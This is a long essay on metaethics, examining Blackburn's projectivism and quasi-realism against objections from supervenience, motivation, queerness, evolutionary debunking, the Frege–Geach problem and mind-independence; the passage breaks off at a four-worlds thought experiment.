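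One realist reply is that only one of the two unmixed worlds is possible. Water is H2O in every possible world, although people who knew no chemistry could imagine otherwise. Similarly, the natural facts about the lie may make it wrong in every possible world, even though the meanings of the words do not reveal this. In that case, there would be no second kind of world to mix with the first. But people know just from understanding moral words that duplicates cannot differ morally, long before they know which natural facts make acts wrong, and Blackburn asks how they know this.

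Noonan (2020), in *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism*, thinks that Blackburn's original formulation, which does not mention mixed worlds, is the best one and withstands the usual criticisms. But he argues that a realist can answer it by treating the names of moral properties as descriptive names of natural properties. Anyone who understands the descriptive name "Jack the Ripper", for example, knows that it stands for one particular person, but need not know which. Similarly, if "wrongness" stands for a natural property, anyone who understands the word knows that if an act is wrong, so is any natural duplicate of it, but may not be able to tell from a natural description whether an act is wrong.

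Noonan's answer doesn't help a non-naturalist such as G. E. Moore. A non-naturalist can say instead that the connection is brute, as Nick Zangwill says of some cases of supervenience in *Explaining Supervenience* (1997). This reply has a serious drawback, because the non-naturalist holds that moral and natural properties are quite different in kind and yet that nothing can differ in its moral properties without differing in its natural ones. McPherson (2011), in *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, finds few attractive ways for non-naturalists to avoid this drawback.

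Moral realists can also deny that the moral supervenes on the natural. In *Moral supervenience*, Hattiangadi (2018) argues that if non-naturalism is true, we can conceive of two naturally identical worlds that differ morally. For example, utilitarianism may be true, so that a trolley driver is permitted to kill one person to save more, but it might have been false in a world with the same natural facts. This makes possible a world where naturally identical lies are all wrong and another where none are. It does not explain why a single world could not contain both kinds of lie, which was Blackburn's question.

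In a note to *An Ethical Dialogue*, Blackburn recommends Mitchell's 2017 paper *Mixed Up about Mixed Worlds* as an "immaculate account" of his argument. Mitchell thinks many critics have attacked something other than the real argument, but also that answering the better objections takes reasoning Blackburn never clearly supplied. Mitchell thinks that the argument, with that reasoning added, threatens not only moral realism but also other theories that understand moral evaluation in a similar way. The argument still seems to me weakest against realists who say wrongness is a natural property.

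### Can a belief move anyone to act?

Hume argued that morals move people to act, that reason alone moves nobody, and that morals therefore cannot come from reason. A modern version runs:

1. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has at least some motivation to do it.
2. A belief motivates nobody who lacks a suitable desire.
3. So a moral judgment is not just a belief, but is or includes an attitude of the kind that moves people.

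People who believe there is an ice cream van outside will go to the door only if they want ice cream, but the judgment that one must help a child who has fallen in a pond seems to motivate without a separate desire. Blackburn's expressivist asks realists why their moral facts should make anyone care. He recalls that Plato's hero leaves the cave, sees the Good, and returns, as far as we are told, with no new way to persuade anyone.

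Realists often reply that some people make moral judgments but are not moved by them. Michael Stocker pointed to tiredness and despair. A woman who has given to famine relief for years may become depressed, still think that she ought to give, and feel no inclination to do so. David Brink's example is the amoralist, who knows what morality requires and doesn't care. Blackburn describes a swindler who empties other people's bank accounts, and says, "It is his heart that is wrong, not his head." Blackburn means that the swindler is not irrational in the way that someone who insisted that 7 + 5 is 13 would be. But if the swindler sincerely agrees that swindling is wrong and feels no reluctance, he is also a counterexample to the first premise.

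A projectivist may answer that the swindler only means that other people call swindling wrong. That could be true of a cynic, but it is hard to believe of the depressed woman, whose words presumably mean what they meant last year. A more plausible answer is that moral judgments normally motivate, and that depression interferes. Blackburn can easily give this answer because he counts settled policies as attitudes, and the woman may keep her policy of giving while she is too depressed to act on it.

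Once the premise is qualified with "normally", though, realists can explain it too, by supposing that most people want to do what is right. Blackburn thinks this gives people "one thought too many", like someone who kisses a partner out of duty. His complaint is fair if people act only from the desire to do right, but less so if that desire works alongside affection and sympathy and motivates them when those feelings don't. For example, an argument might convince someone to stop eating meat before she cares about pigs.

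Some realists reject the second premise instead. John McDowell, for instance, holds that a kind person's view of a situation can move her to act without a separate desire. The argument's conclusion is about a state of mind, so it supports Blackburn's projectivism but not Mackie's, since Mackie thought moral judgments were beliefs.

### Would objective values be too strange?

Mackie argued from queerness:

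1. If there were objective values, recognising one would give anyone a reason to act on it, whatever he or she happened to want.
2. Nothing else we know of is like this, and we would need some special faculty to detect it.
3. We can explain why people believe in objective values without supposing that any exist.
4. So there are probably no objective values.

Mackie's model of an objective value was Plato's Form of the Good. Knowing it would both show a person what to do and make them want to do it. Blackburn's expressivist has a similar worry about demands that exist in the world before we notice them, and asks who issues them. If God does, we can still ask whether they are the right ones. Nature doesn't seem to be the source either, since it includes parasites and viruses and doesn't seem to care how we behave.

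A naturalist about value can deny that objective values would be strange or that we would need a special faculty to find them. If goodness is whatever creates happiness, it isn't strange, and we can find it without any special faculty. But a person who doesn't care about happiness may then have no reason to pursue the good. Wittgenstein's liar, who says he doesn't want to behave better, would have as good an answer as the bad tennis player who says he doesn't want to play better.

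Non-naturalists hold that values have authority over us whatever we want, and argue that other things we accept are odd in the same way. Mackie granted that numbers and necessity look odd to anyone who thinks that all knowledge comes from the senses, but he hoped to account for them in other ways. Reasons for belief are a harder case for him. Someone who can see the rain ought to believe that it is raining, even if he would much rather not believe it. If this "ought" applies whatever he wants, then Mackie's objection to moral values counts against it too.

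Mackie dismissed in passing Moore's claim that goodness is a non-natural quality as "an extravagance". McPherson, who quotes the remark, thinks it would be difficult to be so dismissive now that many influential philosophers defend views like Moore's. Having more defenders doesn't make such values less strange, but strangeness is a disadvantage to weigh against other disadvantages, and how much it matters depends on what else one already believes in.

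### Did evolution aim at evaluative truth?

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against anyone who thinks that some evaluative truths are stance-independent:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of our evaluative judgments.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the stance-independent truths, or that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp them.
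3. If there is no relation, most of our evaluative judgments are probably mistaken.
4. If selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths, realists are committed to a poor scientific explanation.
5. So realists cannot give a satisfactory account of how evolution has influenced our values.

Street supports the evolutionary premise by pointing out that a creature's judgments about its reasons greatly affect its survival and reproduction. A creature that took danger to its life as a reason for doing something would run off cliffs, and one that took kinship as a reason to do harm would attack its offspring. Human beings disagree about a great deal, but nearly everywhere they think that they should stay alive and return favours, and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. They could have thought that a kindness is a reason to harm whoever did it, but hardly anyone does.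 Biologists explain favouritism towards relatives by kin selection and the returning of favours by reciprocal altruism.

Street thinks our ancestors inherited basic evaluative tendencies, which are unreflective pulls to experience something as called for. These tendencies existed long before language, and other animals may share them. She does not think anyone inherits the judgment that favours deserve a return. Differences between people in such judgments probably come mostly from culture and upbringing. Street calls her evolutionary claims speculative and doubts the details, but she thinks the outline is secure enough to argue from.

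Suppose first that evolution's influence on our evaluative judgments was unrelated to the evaluative truths. Our judgments might still be true, but only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Reflection might correct some of our errors, but whenever we assess one evaluative judgment we rely on others, and selection influenced those too.

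Street thinks certain evaluative judgments led our ancestors to behave in ways that helped them reproduce, and that this is a better explanation than the claim that they survived because they could grasp evaluative truths. A parent who feels that a crying baby calls for attention will feed it, and the baby's survival doesn't depend on whether it is a stance-independent truth that she should. Street's explanation assumes less. It also explains why people favour their own children, whereas the realist still has to explain why it happens to be true that they should, and why knowing this was useful. Blackburn's quasi-realist similarly asks the realist what awful consequence would have followed from getting the moral properties wrong.

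David Copp replied in *Darwinian Skepticism about Moral Realism* (2008) that evolution could have brought our moral beliefs close to the truth without selecting them for being true. In his theory, moral truths depend on which rules would best enable a society to meet its needs, including the need for cooperation. Selection favoured cooperative people, so their moral beliefs would tend to approximate those rules. If Copp's theory is correct, the match between our beliefs and the moral truth is not a mysterious coincidence. Street objects that Copp has to assume his theory is correct. She adds that evolution also influenced the moral intuitions that support it.

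David Enoch gives a third-factor account in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010), which assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed our ancestors to value whatever helped them survive, so if survival is good, many of the things they valued really were good. Their beliefs about value match the truths because both are connected to survival, not because the truths caused the beliefs or the beliefs made themselves true. Non-naturalists can accept this account, unlike Copp's.

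Enoch also begins with a value judgment. He can reply that nobody can defend the reliability of eyesight without at some point relying on it. But creatures that had evolved to value suffering could likewise assume that suffering is good and conclude that they had evolved to recognise its goodness. Enoch grants that some luck remains in his account and treats it as a disadvantage of realism. Both replies show that a realist can consistently explain how we came to know evaluative truths, but they are unlikely to reassure someone who already doubts that we know any.

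Street uses her argument to support constructivism rather than projectivism. She says that there is no coincidence to explain if evaluative truths depend on the attitudes that evolution helped to form. A projectivist can use her argument against realists, but needs another argument against her constructivism.

### Who emptied the world of value?

Most of these arguments start from the placement problem, and so begin with a description of the world that uses no evaluative words. Some critics think the problem arises only because philosophers have equated the world with what natural science describes.

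McDowell argues that nature includes more than the realm of scientific laws. He says a good upbringing gives people a "second nature", as natural as their digestion, that enables them to recognise reasons for acting. Akeel Bilgrami traces the idea of a valueless nature to the seventeenth century. He points out that physics may be complete as physics without describing everything, and that no physicist has discovered that it describes everything. He also argues that someone deciding what to do looks outward, at what the situation calls for. If she looked only at her own desires, she could predict what she would do, but she would no longer be deciding.

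Hilary Putnam thought that facts and values were too entangled to separate. A historian who calls an emperor cruel, for example, both describes and condemns him, and Putnam doubted that anyone could isolate the description from the condemnation. Hyslop (1998) reports that Putnam found a similar view in the American pragmatist William James, who thought that fact, value and theory depended on one another.

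Alice Crary, whom McDowell influenced, extends the criticism to animals and people in *Inside Ethics*. As Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* explains, she rejects a "narrower" conception of objectivity, which excludes everything subjective, in favour of a "wider" one that admits some qualities of mind. For example, a researcher recording jealousy in dogs would be wrong to count a dog's excitement at getting a treat for obedience as jealousy. To avoid that mistake, she needs some idea of what matters in a dog's life. Crary considers such an idea already ethical, and concludes that observers can discover moral characteristics in animals by looking.

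A projectivist can accept everything in the example except its last step. A poacher may understand very well what matters to a deer yet feel no concern for the animal. Avner Baz, who is sympathetic to Crary, also wonders whether her claim about "empirically discoverable" moral characteristics can stay plausible and still have the importance she gives it.

Blackburn accepts that Putnam's emperor was cruel. He denies only that we have to mention a value to explain why people call him cruel. If Väyrynen is right about thick terms, the historian's description and condemnation can be separated after all. McDowell and Bilgrami are harder to answer, because they don't offer values as a rival to scientific explanation. To them, Harman's demand that moral facts explain our observations is part of the narrow picture they reject. A projectivist can still ask how a person who perceives a reason differs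 from one who only feels strongly. An appeal to upbringing doesn't answer this, since bad upbringings also produce people who are sure of what they see.

The word "natural" is also hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* considers defining natural facts as those that can feature in causal explanations, but supernatural facts might do that too. Ridge (2025), in *Moral Non-Naturalism*, says that philosophers may disagree as much about how to distinguish naturalism from non-naturalism as about which is correct. Projectivists can avoid some of this difficulty by speaking only of descriptions without evaluative words, although Putnam would deny that such descriptions could fully capture human life.

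### Are the norms of science projected too?

Scientists rely on norms as well as observations. They prefer simple theories to complicated ones that fit the same data, and they think people ought to give up a hypothesis when the evidence counts against it. Putnam concluded from this that science itself depends on values. If every "ought" is a projection, then these norms are projections too, and projectivists seem to have relied on them to reach the scientific picture from which they excluded value.

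This is a serious problem for Mackie. If he extended his error theory to reasons for belief, he would have to say that nobody ought to believe anything, including the error theory, on the basis of evidence.

Blackburn is better placed, because he doesn't regard projection as a mistake. He can say that calling a theory well supported expresses a commitment to relying on it, and that he shares the commitment. Allan Gibbard gave a similar expressivist account of judgments about what is rational. Even if the norms we use to choose a theory come from us, the theory need not be about us. Whether a proton crossed the chamber doesn't depend on anyone's preference for simple theories. A critic may still ask why we should trust these norms, but Blackburn would address that from within science, by looking at which methods have worked.

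In *Pragmatism, quasi-realism, and the global challenge*, David Macarthur and Huw Price (2007) take a more radical view, proposing that expressivism should cover all discourse, including physics. An expressivist about ethics asks what people do with the word "wrong" and why it is useful to them, rather than what it stands for. Macarthur and Price would ask the same questions about "proton" and "twelve". If Blackburn can show that moral talk behaves in every respect like talk about facts, even though it starts from attitudes, it is unclear what he means by saying that other talk really does describe the world. On Macarthur and Price's view, there is no privileged class of descriptions into which values must fit, so the placement problem does not arise.

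This also answers the objection about norms of evidence, since the scientific picture no longer has a special status that those norms could threaten. People may still use the vocabularies of ethics and physics for very different purposes. They talk about protons to keep track of things that affect them whatever they feel, and about morality to coordinate what they do and feel. Harman's comparison would still hold, but as a difference between these purposes.

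Blackburn has resisted going this far. Macarthur and Price open with his complaint about philosophers who are left with "a smooth, undifferentiated view of language". He wants to keep a contrast between describing and expressing because projectivism, as he first presented it, depends on one. It holds that values are projected, not found, and if nothing we say counts as reporting what we have found, the difference between projecting and finding is no longer clear.

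## How a projected value can be called true

Blackburn holds that moral judgments express attitudes. Yet people call these judgments true or false, draw conclusions from them and worry about getting them wrong, none of which makes obvious sense for a cheer or a groan. As a quasi-realist, Blackburn has to show that people may still talk as if they were reporting facts. Blackburn (2002) explained in *Quasi-realism in moral philosophy* that the "quasi" in the name comes from this "as if".

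### The Frege–Geach problem

The hardest part of the task is to account for inferences such as this one:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

It is contradictory to accept the first two lines and deny the third. On a simple expressivist view like Ayer's, someone who asserts the first line expresses disapproval of lying, roughly "Boo to lying!" But someone who asserts the second line need not disapprove of lying. A person who lies without qualms could accept it, and so could a person who is undecided. We also can't translate the second line as "If boo to lying, then boo to getting your little brother to lie." That is not a sentence, because "if" must be followed by something a person can suppose, and "boo to lying" can't be supposed.

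The expressivist therefore seems committed to saying that "lying is wrong" means one thing in the first line and another in the second. The inference would then be invalid, like concluding that a river bank lends money because banks do. Peter Geach raised this difficulty in the 1960s, drawing on Gottlob Frege, and philosophers call it the Frege–Geach problem.

In his dialogue, Blackburn replies with the example of a football fan, who can either sneer at Tottenham or say "Tottenham sucks". A sneer won't fit after "if", but the fan can say that if Tottenham sucks, Everton is even worse. Nobody infers from this that some football teams have a mysterious property of sucking. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks the grammar of moral sentences proves realism, but it doesn't explain what "Tottenham sucks" means after "if".

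Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, credits R. M. Hare with showing what an answer must look like. "Grass is green" and "grass is not green" are true in different circumstances, but "green" means the same in both, because "not" changes the sentence in a regular way. Expressivists can likewise allow that a complex moral sentence expresses a different attitude from its parts. They then need rules for working out that attitude from the parts, and the rules must explain why some moral sentences contradict or follow from others.

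### Blackburn's first solution

In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn imagined a language with no moral predicates. Its speakers put "B!" (for "boo!") or "H!" (for "hooray!") in front of descriptions of things. To discuss an attitude without expressing it, they write it between bars, and they use a semicolon to show that one attitude involves another. D'Aversa, whose doctoral thesis examines Blackburn's attempts at the problem, translates the inference like this:

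1. B!(lying)
2. H!(|B!(lying)| ; |B!(getting your little brother to lie)|)
3. B!(getting your little brother to lie)

The speaker of the second line approves of sensibilities in which disapproval of lying brings with it disapproval of getting your little brother to lie. In effect, she disapproves of having the first attitude without the second. The cheerful liar can agree with her, because he can have a view about how attitudes should go together without having them himself. Blackburn thought that someone who disapproved of lying, and also of this combination, but not of getting his little brother to lie, would have a fractured sensibility that couldn't serve the purposes for which we evaluate things. Presumably he meant that such a person couldn't use it to guide his own choices or advise anyone else. He also expected that speakers of this language would want an easier way to discuss such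 faults, so they would invent a predicate like "wrong", argue about what is true, and end up with something close to English.

The British philosopher Crispin Wright objected that the person with the fractured sensibility has only failed to have a combination of attitudes that he approves of. In Wright's words, "That is a moral failing, not a logical one." Someone who admires people who give blood but never gives any himself, for instance, may be a hypocrite, but he hasn't contradicted himself. G. F. Schueler made the same complaint with the example of a cookie, which a person may approve of because it is enjoyable and disapprove of because it is fattening. He has to decide whether to eat it, but having both attitudes isn't illogical.

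Blackburn answered that philosophers already understand validity in more than one way. Commands, for example, have a logic although they are neither true nor false. Wright therefore needs an argument for restricting validity to sentences that can be true, but Blackburn's answer doesn't show that the clash he described is logical.

D'Aversa finds a further problem in the semicolon that links the two attitudes. If it means that one attitude is "coupled" with the other, their order makes no difference, so "if lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong" would mean the same as "if getting your brother to lie is wrong, lying is wrong". If it means that the first attitude "involves" the second, we still need to know what involving is.

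### Attitudes as goals

Blackburn tried again in *Attitudes and Contents* (1988), this time treating attitudes as goals. To say "hooray" to something is to require it in every ideal world, and to say "boo" to it is to exclude it from all of them. He added tolerance, written "T!", which allows something in at least one ideal world. A set of attitudes is inconsistent if every attempt to describe worlds that satisfy all of them ends in contradiction.

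Blackburn now read the conditional as a choice between commitments. Someone who accepts "if lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong" commits herself either to tolerating lying or to disapproving of getting her brother to lie. If one option becomes unavailable, she must take the other. He described this as being tied to a tree whose branches are the options.

Suppose she boos lying and accepts the conditional, but tolerates getting her brother to lie. Accepting the conditional commits her to either tolerating lying or booing getting her brother to lie. If she tolerates lying, at least one ideal world contains it, but she has already excluded it from all of them. If she boos getting her brother to lie, she excludes that from every ideal world, but she also allows it in at least one. Both options lead to a contradiction, so the original inference is valid.

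This is a better answer to Wright, because the fault is now more like planning to spend noon in both Leeds and London than like failing to live up to something one admires. But D'Aversa points out that inventing a logic for attitudes does not prove that attitudes follow it. Schueler's dieter also has aims that no world could satisfy. Blackburn can reply that the dieter has conflicting inclinations and has not settled on a policy, whereas a moral judgment is more like a policy.

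Bob Hale found sets of attitudes that seem consistent but that Blackburn's rules exclude. For example, someone might think it desirable not to mind when people don't laugh at his feeble jokes, and also not mind if they do. Blackburn's rules carry the laughter he tolerates forward into the more ideal world in which he tolerates its absence, which produces a contradiction. Changing one rule removes the contradiction, but Hale thought the real problem was Blackburn's idea that people approach the ideal in stages and keep everything gained so far. To reach an ideal, people may have to give up some of their attitudes and acquire new ones.

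Hale's other main example is "If Bill stole the money, he should be punished", which combines a factual "if" clause with a moral conclusion. Blackburn's notation allows two readings. On the first, if Bill stole the money, then hooray for punishing him, but the hooray covers only part of the sentence, and it is unclear what attitude the whole sentence expresses. On the second, the hooray covers the whole conditional, that if Bill stole the money, he is punished. This does express an attitude, but when we add the premise that Bill stole the money, Blackburn's logic does not let us conclude that he should be punished.

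Other words besides "if" also cause trouble. Nick Zangwill pointed out that people say "I wonder whether lying is wrong" and "John thinks that lying is wrong" without disapproving of lying. D'Aversa suggests that the first speaker is wondering whether to disapprove of lying, and that the second is attributing disapproval to John. This is plausible for each sentence, but Zangwill wanted one account of what "lying is wrong" means wherever it occurs. Without it, the expressivist can't easily explain why, if Margo thinks that surfing is wrong and everything she thinks is true, it follows that surfing is wrong.

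### Three places for "not"

Even "not" is difficult. Unwin (1999), in *Quasi-Realism, Negation, and the Frege-Geach Problem*, argued that negation is a fundamental difficulty for Blackburn. Schroeder sets out the problem by starting with a sentence like "Jon thinks that lying is wrong", which an expressivist takes to mean that Jon disapproves of lying. We can insert "not" in three places:

| What we say about Jon | The same in terms of disapproval |
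|---|---|
| Jon does not think that lying is wrong | Jon does not disapprove of lying |
| Jon thinks that lying is not wrong | ? |
| Jon thinks that not lying is wrong | Jon disapproves of not lying |

These are three different claims. If Jon has never thought about lying, only the first is true. If he thinks lying is permissible, the second is also true, and if he thinks everyone has a duty to lie, all three are true. But "Jon disapproves of lying" has only two places for a "not", so the expressivist has no translation for the second claim. That claim matters most because "lying is not wrong" contradicts "lying is wrong".

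Schroeder shows that the middle row can't describe disapproval of something else. "Whistling is wrong" and "whistling is not wrong" contradict each other. If both express disapproval, and they contradict each other because the things disapproved of are incompatible, then "whistling is not wrong" must express disapproval of something incompatible with whistling. By the same reasoning, "not whistling is not wrong" must express disapproval of something incompatible with not whistling. Those two things would be incompatible with each other, so nobody could consistently hold both opinions. But people who think whistling is optional hold both without inconsistency.

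Blackburn's tolerance fills the gap in the table, since we can say that Jon tolerates lying. We then need to explain why he can't consistently tolerate lying and disapprove of it. Blackburn treated tolerating something as equivalent to not booing it. If this means only that Jon lacks the attitude of booing, it is the same as the first row, which also covers people who have never thought about lying. If it means more, it uses the "not" that expressivists are trying to explain.

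Schroeder argues that this inconsistency, between disapproving of something and tolerating it, is of an unfamiliar kind. Intending to go to a party is inconsistent with intending not to go because a person then has the same attitude to two incompatible things. Believing is like intending in this way, but wondering isn't, since anyone who wonders whether it is raining also wonders whether it is not. Disapproval and tolerance are supposed to be different attitudes to the same thing, and we have few clear examples of inconsistency between such attitudes. Schroeder finds the same gap in the theories of Gibbard and of Horgan and Timmons, which describe the attitude that "lying is not wrong" would have to express but don't explain why there is any such attitude.

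His own solution splits disapproval into two parts. He introduces a general positive attitude called "being for", and suggests that to disapprove of lying is to be for blaming people for lying. This provides the missing place for "not". Jon may not be for blaming people for lying, he may be for not blaming them, or he may be for blaming people for not lying. Disapproval and tolerance are then the same attitude towards incompatible things, just like intending to go and intending not to go.

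The inference about the little brother then works too. Let A stand for blaming people for lying, and B for blaming people for getting their little brothers to lie. Someone who accepts both premises is for A and for "not A, or B". If she denies the conclusion, she is also for "not B". Nobody can do all three, because A rules out "not A" and so leaves only B, which "not B" excludes. Schroeder has to assume that being for incompatible things is inconsistent in the way that intending incompatible things is. Expressivists are more entitled to assume this than to assume an unexplained clash between tolerance and disapproval.

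Schroeder showed only that his solution works for purely evaluative sentences, and Hale's sentence about Bill mixes an evaluation with a fact. To handle it the same way, expressivists would have to treat the belief that Bill stole the money as another case of being for something, which is much harder to accept. In his book *Being For*, also from 2008, Schroeder concluded that no account with these advantages extends to tense or words like "might", and that expressivism is coherent but false. That conclusion depends on his claim that every satisfactory solution must have this structure, but a quasi-realist who rejects the claim still has to explain why "lying is wrong" and "lying is not wrong" contradict each other.

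### Two routes to truth

Blackburn calls this piecemeal work the slow track. As Joyce explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is also a fast track, on which the quasi-realist first earns the right to call moral sentences true. If "lying is wrong" can be true or false, it can presumably follow "if" like any other sentence. The inference is then valid because its premises can't all be true unless its conclusion is.

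The quickest way to earn this right is to adopt a deflationary theory of truth, also called minimalism. On this theory, someone who says "It is true that lying is wrong" is only saying that lying is wrong, so anyone entitled to the shorter sentence is entitled to the longer one. Blackburn's quasi-realist applies this to the question of whether we must give part of our income to charity. If we decide that we must, we think it is true that we must, and if we can't decide, we don't know what is true. Deciding is the hard part, and no further question about truth remains after it. For the same reason, he won't say that people who disagree each have "their own truth". If he thinks that everyone ought to give at least 10% and someone else denies it, he thinks the other person is wrong. A relativist who calls them both right has only avoided taking a position on charity.

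But a deflationist explains what "it is true that" adds to a sentence we already understand, whereas the Frege–Geach problem is about how we understand the sentence. This is one reason to keep working on the slow track as well, and Blackburn thinks progress there makes the fast track more secure.

*Minimalism and quasi-realism* raises a different objection. If minimalism can deal with moral sentences after "if" so easily, it is hard to see why anyone should accept Blackburn's revision of logic. Projectivists also can't rely on minimalism everywhere, because they think we project values but not, say, tables. To keep this contrast, they apparently need a more substantial kind of truth for sentences about tables. Macarthur and Price avoid this difficulty by giving up the contrast, which Blackburn keeps.

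Deflationism also does little to explain how moral judgments can be mistaken. People often say "I think eating meat is all right, but I could be wrong", and Blackburn needs to explain what attitude the second half expresses. In *Spreading the Word* he proposed a more ambitious account of truth. We can improve a sensibility by learning more, imagining other people's lives more vividly or removing inconsistencies. On this account, a moral judgment is true if it belongs to the set of attitudes we would reach by taking every opportunity for improvement. The meat-eater's doubt is then a worry that she would give up her attitude if she improved her sensibility, for example by learning more about pigs.

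Hale objected that this assumes all such improvements lead to the same views. One person may care most about loyalty and another about fairness, and each may become better informed and more consistent without their views getting any closer. A quasi-realist can answer that if they discover that someone with an equally admirable sensibility disagrees with them, they should hold their own views less firmly, and that doing so is itself an improvement. That might bring them to agree on some issues, but not obviously on all of them.

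### Can a quasi-realist be deeply wrong?

Whether a change counts as an improvement is itself an evaluative question, which people have to answer with the sensibilities they already have. Andy Egan based an objection on this in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007). He accepts that quasi-realists can explain most moral mistakes as attitudes that would not survive improvement, but his objection concerns fundamental mistakes, which would survive every change that the person making them would regard as an improvement.

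Suppose Ralph despises foreigners. He is consistent and well informed, and he would regard any change that led him to respect them as corruption. Jane can still say that Ralph is wrong, because she judges him by her own standards. But she may also ask whether one of her own convictions could be mistaken in the same way. If her doubt is only a worry that the conviction would not survive improvement in her outlook, she has nothing left to doubt once she supposes that it would. Quasi-realism therefore seems to guarantee Jane, but not Ralph, against fundamental error, although Ralph could use the same reasoning to exempt himself. Egan objects that each quasi-realist has to regard herself as immune to a kind of mistake that she thinks everyone else can make, even if she accepts that some of her present opinions are wrong.

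In his 2009 reply, Blackburn denied that quasi-realists have to accept this asymmetry. The guarantee would require Jane to treat "if I would still believe this after every improvement, it is true" as knowable without further inquiry. A quasi-realist can say that accepting this conditional means taking a conceited attitude towards her own sensibility, rather than adopting a harmless definition, and that Jane has every reason to reject it. She knows that people like Ralph exist and feel no less sure than she does. She can therefore fear that a better sensibility than hers would reject her conviction, even if nothing she would recognise as an improvement would ever lead her to reject it herself.

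This removes the guarantee, but only if "better" means more than "better by Jane's present standards". A realist can say that it means closer to the moral facts. The quasi-realist can say only that calling a sensibility better expresses approval of it, and it is unclear how Jane can approve of a sensibility without knowing what it is like. Perhaps she can do so in a general way, as someone may defer to a wiser friend before hearing the friend's advice. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) argues instead that the charge of smugness loses much of its force once we consider what is bad about being smug and what the opposite virtue requires.

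### Has the quasi-realist become a realist?

If all of this succeeds, Blackburn can say that hurting the cat is wrong, that this is true, that it is a fact, and even that it would be a fact whatever anybody thought, though the meaning of that last claim is disputed. A realist says the same things, so it is no longer clear what he and the realist disagree about.

Wright raised this worry soon after *Spreading the Word* appeared. Blackburn had written that Hume did not deny that there are causes, but explained our talk of causes as a reaction to a world that has no such feature. Yet someone who has earned the right to talk about causes can't say that there are no causes in the world. In the same way, a projectivist who has earned the right to say that cruelty really is wrong has no obvious way to say that its wrongness is projected. Wright concluded that projectivism makes sense only if quasi-realism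 fails somewhere, so that moral truth differs in some respect from the truth of ordinary descriptions.

In 2004 James Dreier called the general problem "creeping minimalism". A deflationary account of truth is easy to extend. A fact is whatever a true sentence states, so it is a fact that lying is wrong. If lying is wrong, it has the property of being wrong. Someone who sincerely says that lying is wrong believes that it is. Each step looks harmless, but together they let an expressivist accept every sentence that philosophers have used to define realism. Expressivists can no longer even define their view as the denial that moral judgments are beliefs.

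Dreier answered by looking for the difference in how each side explains what it is to make a moral judgment. When Blackburn explains what it is for Jane to think that the youths are acting wrongly, he mentions the cat's suffering, Jane's disapproval, and the use people have for such attitudes in living together. He doesn't have to mention wrongness. A realist thinks this leaves out what the thought is about, just as an explanation of what it is to think about protons would be incomplete if it never mentioned protons.

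This question differs slightly from Harman's, which was what caused Jane's judgment. A non-naturalist who thinks wrongness causes nothing may agree with Blackburn about the causes, but will still insist that Jane's thought is about wrongness and that we can't explain what it is to have the thought without saying so. A naturalist who identifies wrongness with causing needless suffering will say that Blackburn has mentioned wrongness under another name. Blackburn can reply that Jane and the youths may agree completely about the suffering and still disagree about whether the act is wrong.

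The difference also remains if Blackburn says, as people ordinarily do, that Jane disapproves because the act is wrong. He can take this as a way of pointing to the cruelty that moved her and sharing her disapproval of it. But he denies that we need the word "wrong" to explain what her disapproval is, so he has to describe it without relying on the idea of wrongness. McDowell doubts that anyone can do this.

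## Whether value would remain if nobody valued anything

Blackburn says that hurting a cat would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. Many critics think a projectivist is not entitled to say this. They argue that if values come from attitudes, different attitudes would have given us different values, and cruelty would be fine in any society where everybody enjoyed it. By the same reasoning, if every creature with attitudes died, nothing would be good or bad any more.

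### If everyone approved of cruelty

Samuel Kerstein, a defender of Kantian ethics, made the first part of this objection. He thought that, on Blackburn's account, a person is obliged to do something because she feels uneasy about not doing it. Someone who lacks the feeling would then lack the obligation, so a man with no sympathy for a minority would have no duty to stop abusing it.

Blackburn answers that Kerstein has confused two projects, which he names after Hume's anatomist and painter. The anatomist describes the states of mind that people express when they moralise. The painter explains why people have the particular obligations they have. Blackburn speaks as an anatomist when he says that moral thought comes from sentiments. But he says parents must look after their small children because the children are dependent and nobody else will meet their needs. A father who stops caring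 about his daughter owes her as much as before, just as a borrower who stops caring about his debt still owes the money.

Blackburn accepts that if we had never had our feelings about children, we would not condemn parents who neglect them, and might well neglect our own. He thinks this is harmless to projectivism, because it does not follow that parents without such feelings have no obligation to care for their children.

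Blackburn treats imaginary societies in the same way. If we hear of a people who admire harsh and negligent parents, we react at least as badly as we would if the parents knew they were failing, because the admiration does nothing for the children and is horrible in itself. We use our own attitudes when we react. Hossein Khani explains in *Blackburn's Wittgenstein* that Blackburn does not consider this a defect, since nobody can reach a verdict without using the parts of the mind that produce verdicts. "Cruelty would be wrong even if we all approved of it" is therefore a moral claim. It expresses disapproval of cruelty wherever it happens, including places where people approve of it, and anyone with a decent sensibility will accept it.

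Some wrongs do depend on what people think. Blackburn imagines a community where it is insulting to give a present in return for a present. Doing so is wrong there, but would not be if people felt differently. Neglecting a child is wrong whatever people think of it, because the child's needs go unmet. If someone claimed that general admiration made the neglect all right, Blackburn would regard this as a moral disagreement and say that the person was wrong.

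*Why Quasi-Realism cannot Accommodate Moral Mind-Independence* (2022) objects that most people take the independence of morality from minds to be a claim about morality, not a claim within it. Quasi-realists would then have to say that most metaethicists have made an obvious mistake without noticing, or that ordinary speakers don't understand their own words. The point about ordinary speakers is weak, since the surveys described earlier give little reason to think they have a settled view. The point about metaethicists is harder to dismiss. A critic who asks whether the wrongness of cruelty depends on us usually disapproves of cruelty already, so Blackburn's disapproval of it doesn't answer her question.

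### One dog in four worlds

To compare Blackburn's answer with others, imagine these four worlds:

1. In our world, a man beats a chained dog for fun, and most people who hear about it disapprove.
2. The same thing happens, but everyone approves, and they would still approve after vividly imagining what the dog is going through.
3. The dog is the only creature with a mind. A falling rock has pinned its leg, and it is in pain.
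4. There are no minds. The rock falls on a meadow and crushes the flowers.

Nobody is cruel in the last two worlds, so the question to ask about all four is whether what happens is bad.

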